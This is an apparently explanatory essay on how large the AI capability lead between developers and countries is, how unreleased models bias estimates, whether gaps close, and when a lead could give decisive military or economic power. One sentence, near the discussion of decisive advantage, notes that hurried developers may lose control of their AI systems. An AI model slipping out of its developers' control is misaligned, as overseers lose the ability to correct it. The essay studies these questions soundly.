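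CAISI's trend line, which is meant to compare countries, put the United States about eight months ahead of China in May. Others think the gap is much smaller. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. The article's headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks. The case for a smaller gap rested on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 trailed only the two newest American models. The institutes' hacking tests of K3 point to a much larger gap, at least in the skills most relevant to cyberattacks.

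The United States has a wider lead in computing power than in any of the test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Neither comparison measures one developer's lead over its nearest rival, because several American companies could be tied. The scores behind Epoch AI's May estimate allow a direct comparison of developers' released models.

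| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

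OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 2.7 points, or about two months at the frontier's recent pace of 15 points a year. That is roughly a third of the gap to the best open-weight model. The uncertainty ranges for the top four developers all include the scores from 156 to 163. Epoch AI's standard for open-weight models ignores differences that are not significant, and by that standard Google DeepMind might not have been behind at all.

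First place also changed hands often. Gemini 3 Pro outscored OpenAI's best model in November 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro moved ahead three weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro regained the top score for Google in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro took it back for OpenAI in March. The margin was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores each time, except perhaps the first, when Gemini 3 Pro led by more than 3 points.

Leads were still short in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first, above Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 8 points more than Argon. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI must have been smaller, since Astra had scored more than 166. At the two recent rates of improvement, even an 8-point lead would amount to only three and a half to six and a half months of progress.

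Epoch AI's index averages over many skills, so it could conceal a large lead in one that matters for seizing power. CAISI's July results help check for this because they include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public. Mythos Preview scored 57% at building attacks on browser software, while GPT-5.5 scored 41%. It also led by about 9 points at repairing software. But GPT-5.5 did better on the other hacking test, by 71% to 66%, and slightly better on GPQA Diamond. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a substantial advantage over OpenAI in one dangerous skill but was not ahead in everything.

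### What unreleased models do to the estimates

Almost every published lag is measured from release dates, not from when companies first had the models. Suppose a follower releases a model *L* months after the leader released an equally capable one. If the leader kept its model private for *h* months before release and the follower kept its own private for *k* months, the true lag is *L* + *h* − *k* months. For example, if *L* is four, *h* is three and *k* is one, the true lag is six months.

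These delays can be as long as the lags. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it. An open-weight model that matched o3 four months after o3's release would have been almost eight months behind the announcement, and further behind OpenAI's first internal version. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI inferred from such delays that the gap to the real frontier is probably larger than the measured gap.

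If leading companies always delay releasing their models by the same amount, each estimate of the lag is too short, but the trend is still accurate. A changing delay is more misleading because it also distorts the trend. If leading companies went from holding models back for one month to holding them back for four, and followers released theirs immediately, the measured lag could stay at four months while the real lag grew from five months to eight.

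Companies may also never release a model to the public. On CAISI's test of attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, which was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, a model anyone could buy, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, which was not public. A ranking limited to public models would have left out almost half of the 36-point gap.

Followers have unreleased abilities too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If the company kept a version without that cut, tests of the public version would understate what Moonshot can do. For open-weight models in general, measured lags probably still tend to be too short, since their developers tend to publish soon after training.

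Between the leading developers, even the direction of the bias is unknown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have reasons to hold models back, and outsiders can't tell whose private model is strongest. Two companies whose public models score equally might be several months apart, and the company with the second-best public model might have the best private one.

These hidden models matter much less for estimates of misuse by the general public. A criminal without inside access or stolen weights can't use an unreleased model, and testers can examine the open-weight models a criminal would use. Published lags may overstate the gap between what criminals can do with closed models and with open-weight ones, because CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards off, while paying customers get them with those safeguards on. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten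 attack-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards it does have.

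## Whether the gap will close, hold or widen

In the worked example, falling costs left the gap between leader and follower at exactly 20 points because the score was a logarithm. Researchers at MIT have shown that with some other measures of performance, a follower with a tiny fixed budget eventually almost catches up with a leader whose budget grows every year, while with others the gap grows without limit.

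### Why small budgets might catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will make AI models converge. A meek model is one trained or run on a small budget. The paper compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, roughly as the developers of the largest models did between 2010 and 2022. Each year, both developers get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar from better chips and 2.8 times as much out of each operation from better algorithms. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the large developer's about 14-fold.

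Performance here means loss, a model's error in predicting the next word, so lower is better. It follows a scaling law, an equation that other researchers fitted to the results of earlier training runs:

*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict human text perfectly. Ten times as much effective compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The table applies the equation to both developers.

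| Year | Large developer's spending | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

At first the large developer improves much faster, so the gap opens. Later it has almost no loss left to remove, while the small developer still has plenty. By year 15 the large developer would be spending $195 billion on a model, and its advantage would have shrunk to 0.034.

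If the two developers' effective compute grows by yearly factors of *a* and *b*, and the scaling law's exponent *α* is 0.155, the gap peaks after ln(ln *b*/ln *a*) / (*α* ln(*b*/*a*)) years, or about 3.3 years with these numbers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a $1,000 model was last at the frontier in about 2017, which puts the peak in about 2020. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057, the peak comes about ten years after the start. The date of the peak is therefore uncertain, but the gap eventually closes under either law.

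The gap closes sooner for people who only want to run a model. When running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times as large, and training a model of that size well takes about a hundred times as much computation. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model, and the gap disappears if the developer gives the user access to it, which Anthropic didn't do with Mythos Preview.

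The evidence for convergence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But prices depend on sellers' profit margins as well as on technology. When they instead compared models with 7 billion parameters, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They call those data inconclusive. Their own model predicts that the gap for models of that size will keep widening until about 2027, so the result doesn't refute their model.

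A small gap in loss can also accompany a large gap in ability. Very few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning to add barely lowers a model's loss. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer, who could see both models' predictions, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model was better. The observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 79, still only a short paragraph, at year 15.

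The paper names two situations in which its argument may fail. First, the scaling law describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems, and nobody knows whether the same diminishing returns apply. Second, a slight advantage can decide a contest, as in a sprint. Both matter for the concentration of power, which involves contests and may involve abilities that no human text demonstrates.

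### Measures that converge and measures that diverge

In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of the earlier paper's researchers, worked out which measures the conclusion holds for. They treat performance as a function *P*(*C*) that never falls as effective compute *C* rises. They again let two developers' effective compute grow by yearly factors *a* and *b*, where *b* > *a* > 1. They call a measure "meek" if the difference *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀) shrinks to zero over time for all such *a* and *b*, and "mighty" otherwise.

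They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure with no upper limit that grows reasonably regularly is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. The threshold is log log *C* because log *C* eventually grows in proportion to *t* log *b* for one developer and *t* log *a* for the other. Their ratio is constant, and taking a second logarithm turns it into a constant difference. Log log *C* rises by only 0.69 when *C* goes from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰, and hardly any measure that people use grows that slowly.

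| Measure | How it changes with effective compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in predicting text | Falls toward a floor | Closes |
| Score on a fixed test | Rises toward 100% | Closes |
| Chance of beating a fixed opponent | Rises toward 100% | Closes |
| Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) | In proportion to log *C* | Grows steadily |
| Length of task finished half the time | As a power of *C* | Grows exponentially |
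| Playing strength in games without a ceiling | As a power of *C* | Grows exponentially |

Several of these rows describe the same ability in different units. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% on a test gains less than one percentage point, but it adds a nine to its score, which means its error rate falls tenfold. Under the scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation, so a developer that can keep paying for more computation keeps adding nines long after the test scores have become indistinguishable.

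The same thing happens when the two developers' effective compute grows equally fast, as it does if the only change is that computing gets cheaper for everyone. Suppose the leader has 100 times as much effective compute as the follower, 10⁶ units against 10⁴, and cheaper computing multiplies both by 10,000. Suppose also that a model with effective compute *C* has an error rate of *C*^(−0.1) and can manage tasks of up to *C*^0.5 minutes.

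| | Follower before | Leader before | Gap before | Follower after | Leader after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 100-fold | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100-fold |
| Error rate | 0.398 | 0.251 | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.058 |
| log₁₀ *C* | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Task length in minutes | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |

The gap in error rates shrinks by more than half, the gap in logarithms stays the same, and the gap in task length grows a hundredfold. The ratios don't change. Both before and after, the leader can manage tasks ten times as long as the follower's, and the follower makes about 1.6 times as many errors. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower stays two years behind. Falling costs therefore leave the gap unchanged when it is measured in ratios, logarithms or months, but not when it is measured as a difference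 in error rate or task length.

Games show why this matters for the two risks. In the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Suppose a human expert has a strength of 1, a follower has 10, and a leader has 100. The follower beats the expert 91% of the time and the leader does so 99% of the time. If both systems become a hundred times stronger, they beat the expert 99.9% and 99.99% of the time, so they are practically equal against the expert. But the leader still wins 91% of its games against the follower.

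An attacker with a fixed target is like a player facing the expert, while a state whose rival has its own AI is like a player facing the other system. This supports separating misuse risk from power-concentration risk, but not for every kind of misuse. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some capabilities relevant to misuse may have no ceiling, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast an attack runs, or how well it adapts to defenders who fight back. A cheap model may match the best one at reproducing a known software flaw but still be much worse at attacking ten thousand companies in an afternoon.

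Their results also imply that chip controls can preserve a lasting lead only in abilities where more is always better. If an ability has a ceiling, a restricted country eventually catches up, as long as its own chips and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate.

Fogelson and colleagues project that a developer with a fixed budget would repeat the leader's progress at about 55% of the leader's speed, and so fall more than five months further behind every year. Open-weight developers have instead stayed several months behind, presumably because they have raised their budgets and copied what the leaders do.

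### Larger budgets and secret methods

The simplest way for a leader to widen its advantage is to increase spending faster than its rivals. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson attribute progress at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period they studied. Algorithmic improvements shared across the field raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. They conclude that no developer is likely to stay in front unless its computing power keeps growing rapidly.

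Below the frontier they found almost the reverse. The computation needed to reach a modest level of performance fell by a factor of up to 8,000, because of shared algorithms, individual developers' methods and improvements specific to particular models. If the same pattern holds for dangerous abilities, better methods would be the main reason an old capability takes less computation to reach, while the leader would stay ahead mainly through bigger budgets. Misuse risk and power-concentration risk would then depend on different causes as well as different measures of capability.

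The leading developers can't outspend everyone else forever. Fogelson and colleagues note that developers need revenue to grow quickly enough to pay for the next, larger training run. If revenue grows too slowly, the gap in computing power may shrink.

Leaders can also keep their algorithms secret. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 61-fold advantage equals a lead of about 21 months. But that figure compares the most and least efficient developers, so it is a poor guide to the gap between the leader and its closest rival. A follower with better methods can also make up for having fewer chips.

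At least one leading developer believes its methods would help its competitors. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

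On measures with a ceiling, secrecy delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues find that their result holds as long as the progress everyone shares doesn't stop completely.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months is more valuable when progress is faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute for the largest training runs grows more than tenfold a year, because developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year and better algorithms cut the computation required by a factor of three. At exactly tenfold a year, a six-month lead gives the leading developer 10^0.5, or about 3, times as much effective compute as the one behind. If progress were ten times faster, six months would bring what now takes five years, and the same lead would give 10^5, or 100,000, times as much.

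| Pace of progress | Growth of effective compute in a year | Value of a six-month lead | Lag if the lead stays worth about 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10-fold | About 3 times | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 100-fold | 10 times | 3 months |
| Ten times as fast | 10¹⁰-fold | 100,000 times | 18 days |

The last two columns make different assumptions about when the follower's research speeds up. If a developer's research speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to do the work, a follower six months behind speeds up six months after the leader. By then the leader has had half a year of much faster progress, so its lead in effective compute grows from about 3 times to 100,000 times, although the lag is still six months. If everyone speeds up on the same day instead, perhaps because companies sell their best AI research assistants to one another, the leader's advantage stays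 at about 3 times, and the follower needs only 18 days to reach the leader's current level.

The advantage from a 100,000-fold lead in effective compute would again depend on how capability is measured. With the exponents from the earlier illustration, the leader could manage tasks 316 times as long as the follower's, but would still make about a third as many errors.

The best evidence that such a speed-up has begun comes from METR's study of Anthropic, as summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged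 from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other developers. Much of the evidence concerned problems with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

To double the overall pace of progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI assistance doesn't speed up the part of progress that comes from additional chips, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important, researchers have to do four to nine times as much work, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Because the easiest discoveries come first, keeping up the faster pace also takes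 more work every month. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the study, estimates a speed-up of about tenfold for each researcher, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelvefold.

The same reasoning suggests the 100,000-fold lead would be hard to reach. To make overall progress ten times faster without more chips, researchers would have to work more than a hundred times as fast, and even that assumes they don't run short of new ideas. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, because each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find.

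Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026, the same month as Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to extra computing power and organizational investment. Yet at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

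The two statements may be compatible. If discoveries are getting harder, AI could be doing much useful research while progress continues at the same pace as before. The chief was also describing faster releases in an interview, whereas the October finding was based on an internal index of capability. The index is better evidence about pace, though it covers only the period before the interview.

If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while Google's stayed the same, Anthropic would have gained about a year of progress on Google. Scores for released models don't show a gain that large. The two companies were almost level in April, and Anthropic's lead in November was at most six and a half months. Google may have sped up too, Anthropic's acceleration may be smaller than METR's central estimate, or the difference may lie in unreleased models.

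Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, took METR's findings as a reason to expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress at Anthropic is already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

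METR's report was the largest influence on that forecast, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. An early date also doesn't determine what happens to the lead. If several companies automate their research within weeks of one another, progress could be extremely fast without putting any of them far ahead.

### Copying, theft and ceilings

Followers can learn from others' discoveries by reading published research, hiring a rival's staff and studying the models it releases. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower's speed as *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is its distance behind the leader, and *δ* is the share of that distance that copying closes each month. Copying adds more speed when the follower is further behind, because there is more to copy.

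If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, faster than *a*, the gap settles at *G* = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. At that distance the follower copies just enough to keep up, even though the leader has better researchers and more chips. In an invented example, the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower's own research yields 3, and copying closes 12.5% of the gap each month. The table shows how changing each number affects the gap.

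| | Gap once it settles | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 points | 6.4 months |
| Leader advances twice as fast | 18 points | 7.2 months |
| Secrecy halves the rate of copying | 16 points | 12.8 months |
| Follower's own research yields twice as much | 6 points | 4.8 months |

Doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap in points but adds less than a month to the lag. This could explain why followers have stayed a similar number of months behind as the frontier has sped up. Secrecy affects the lag much more than speed does, so a leader that stopped releasing its models might gain more time than one that improved them faster.

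Copying can't take a follower past the leader, because it slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs twelve months to catch up. The 81% comes from values Gan chose to reproduce the AI Futures Project's assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to close it, not from measurement.

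Cheaper and more plentiful computing also lets a follower close a fixed capability gap faster. Gan considers two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI but continue to add computing power. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need twelve months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. By then the leader would have less than half as much time to respond, even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

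A follower can copy a rival's model by training on its outputs only if outsiders can use the model. Theft would give the follower access even to a system that the leader kept for its own research. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies soon build AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

A follower that stole the leader's algorithms would close only part of the gap. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips and its algorithms are ten times as efficient, giving it 100 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader is two years ahead. Stealing the algorithms would cut that advantage to ten times, or one year. Stealing the model's weights would immediately give the follower an equally capable model. But the leader could still run ten times as many copies,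 and if those copies were doing AI research, it might soon be ahead again.

Finally, followers may gain ground because leaders run out of room to improve. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares successive models from the same developers and finds that developers improve most in the skills where they lag. If a model scores 10 points below its developer's usual standard in some skill, after allowing for general progress, the analysis implies that the developer's next model will be only about 3.6 points below that standard. A stronger rival did not predict a better next model. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but part of it may be chance, since a model that does unusually badly on a test is likely to have a successor that does better.

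## How large a lead must be to give lasting power

A gap between two developers' models gives power only when the developers, or the states behind them, compete for something. How much power it gives depends on how reliably the better competitor wins that kind of contest. For example, a slightly faster runner wins nearly every race, while a slightly better poker player still loses on many evenings.

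### From a lead to a chance of winning

Economists use contest success functions to describe how each side's resources affect its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds. In the ratio form, a side with resources *A* beats a side with resources *B* with probability

*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* sets how much a numerical advantage counts.

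| Stronger side's advantage | Chance of winning if *m* = 1 | If *m* = 5 | If *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 62% | 87% |
| Twofold | 67% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| Tenfold | 91% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

With *m* = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model for ranking players. As *m* rises without limit, the formula approaches the Lanchester equations of military combat, in which the larger force always wins. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out that multiplying both sides' resources by the same number doesn't change the odds.

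In the difference form, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *B*))), where *k*, like *m* in the ratio form, sets how much a lead in resources raises the chance of winning. If *k* is 0.04 and the two sides have resources of 100 and 50, the stronger side wins 88% of the time. If both sides double their resources, to 200 and 100, the stronger side wins 98% of the time. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, it would win 67% of the time in both cases.

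The claim that falling costs leave power-concentration risk unchanged therefore assumes something like the ratio form, in which the ratio of the two sides' strengths decides the contest. If the difference decides it instead, cheaper AI helps the leader even when everyone improves by the same proportion. The result also depends on how strength is measured. If strength is the logarithm of effective compute, the difference form gives the same odds as the ratio form, because doubling both sides' compute doesn't change the difference between the logarithms. But if strength is the length of the tasks a model can finish, shared progress widens the difference, and the odds are very different.

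Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit battles on an open field, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He expects the difference form to apply where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, one side may also give up without a fight. In one of his examples, the two sides fight equally well, and the outcome depends on how much each wants to win. The prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second. The first invests about 66, and the second invests nothing but still keeps 7% of the prize.

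We can convert a lead in time into odds of winning if we also assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that military strength is proportional to effective compute raised to the power *q*. In the ratio form, a lead of *T* years then gives odds of 10^(*qmT*) to 1, so a 99% chance of winning requires a lead of about 2/(*qm*) years. The table uses *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5.

| Gain in strength from ten times the compute | *m* | Lead needed for a 99% chance | Lead needed if progress is ten times faster |
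|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 1 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1.26-fold | 5 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 3.2-fold | 1 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 3.2-fold | 5 | 10 months | 1 month |

The values of *q* and *m* are invented, and no war between states with advanced AI has provided data to estimate them. Still, the eight-month lead over China that CAISI estimated for the United States in May 2026 would be too short in every row at the current pace. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter chip controls and less copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. At the current pace, that would be enough only in the last row.

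### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that a state be able to get its way through every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has the advantage if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A state could meet Pimpale's standard for only a week, and it would then have to attack or make a credible threat within that week to gain anything lasting.

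*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress becomes explosive. In those months, the leader might build vastly superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small head start could become a large lead between whole economies. An economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), so its growth keeps accelerating. If one of two such economies is a single unit of time ahead, it starts out 2.7 times as large as the other. It is 20 times as large after one unit of time and about 150 times as large after two. If growth were steady, with a size of eᵗ, it would stay 2.7 times as large. The gap widens even though the leader doesn't obstruct the follower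 or manage its economy any better. The model has no set length for a unit of time and no set point at which the acceleration stops, and if both economies eventually reached the same ceiling, the follower would catch up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that a temporary leader could gain advantages that a follower can't copy. It might buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations in its favor.

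Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would give one side dominance. In their example, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the same point about superintelligence (ASI). Reaching ASI a week before China would not automatically give the United States dominance, and China would probably keep its position as long as its AI remained nearly as good.

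Aschenbrenner could accept all of this, since he also thinks that dominance requires a large capability gap, but he expects a few months to be enough to open one. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly a small lead grows, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even a very fast takeoff might not benefit the leader. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of their systems, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate others.

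### Nuclear deterrence

Contest success functions leave out what the loser can do to the winner. A 99% chance of winning a war is worth little to a government if the other side can destroy its cities before surrendering. Nuclear states try to guarantee that they could do such damage by maintaining a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate after being attacked. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give the example of Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large, and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. When both sides have nuclear weapons, they explain, the outcome depends less on resources than on which side is more willing to risk escalation. A state defending its own survival usually has more at stake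 than one trying to dominate it.

AI could weaken this deterrent in three ways: by helping an attacker find and destroy every weapon at once, by disabling the systems that transmit launch orders, or by making missile defense effective. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three will remain very hard. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

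Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one escapes is about 40%. Even if the attacker's success rate rises to 99% per submarine, that chance is still about 10%. The attacker can't rehearse the operation, and the defender can use decoys and jamming without having the best AI. A country that is behind in AI can therefore keep its deterrent if hiding submarines remains much easier than finding them. The attacker needs extraordinary absolute capability, which a large lead doesn't guarantee.

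In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has been the main obstacle to countering a rival's nuclear weapons, and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would go bankrupt first. A country with a large AI lead could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

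However, Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and his example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would still cost as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve, given the spending figures he cites for two rocket companies. Research, development and administration make up between half and roughly 70% of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale expects some of those savings, because much of the price of a specialized component covers design and testing. He also expects defense contractors to save more than commercial companies.

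The attacker might not need to destroy the enemy's whole arsenal. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy of limiting the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a government believed this, AI that let it destroy 90% of an enemy's arsenal would give it some bargaining power. Most academic specialists disagree, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating.

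Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. A rival can see thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors and respond to them, but it might not notice that AI has made the attacker much better at interpreting the satellite images and signals it already collects. Such an advantage could appear without warning, though the attacker's leaders would still have to trust it enough to risk their country's survival on it.

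### Production time and theft

Armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily. Anthropic argues that a government could field new capabilities within weeks, such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms. These mostly improve the software for weapons and computers that a state already has. New submarines, missiles and satellites take much longer to field, however capable the AI that designs them.

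Suppose a new weapon takes three years to build in large numbers, and a rival learns how to build it six months after the leader does. If both work at the same speed, the leader has the weapon to itself for six months. The three years of construction don't extend the leader's advantage, but they give the rival time to notice and prepare, perhaps by hiding more of its missiles.

A short lead matters more when production grows quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if automated factories built more factories, with construction times like today's, output could double about every two and a half years. If robots earned enough to pay for their own replacement twice a year, it could double every six months. A six-month head start would give the leader 15% more output in the first case and twice as much in the second. If output doubled every month, it would give the leader 64 times as much.

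Some weapons may also need little industrial capacity to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so a state might build such a force quickly and in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more weight to the slow progress of robotics. They cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

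Theft threatens a lead in models much more than a lead in factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states. A rival that stole the leader's model weights still couldn't copy a fleet of satellites or a chip factory. A leader that expects theft therefore has a reason to turn its advantage into physical assets quickly.

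A lead can also be dangerous before it is large enough to use. Patell and Guest warn that a rival might start a preventive war if it wrongly believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Such a war is less likely if the rival expects to catch up, because it would then see the danger as temporary.

### How an economic lead could become permanent

Economic dominance can build up without a single decisive moment, through an advantage that keeps producing further advantages. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process with two competing economies. Better AI can speed up research on the next generation, and wide use can generate data that improves AI models. Income from AI can pay for more chips, which make the models better and allow more people to use them. Meanwhile, the lagging economy copies the leader's technology and makes its own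 investments.

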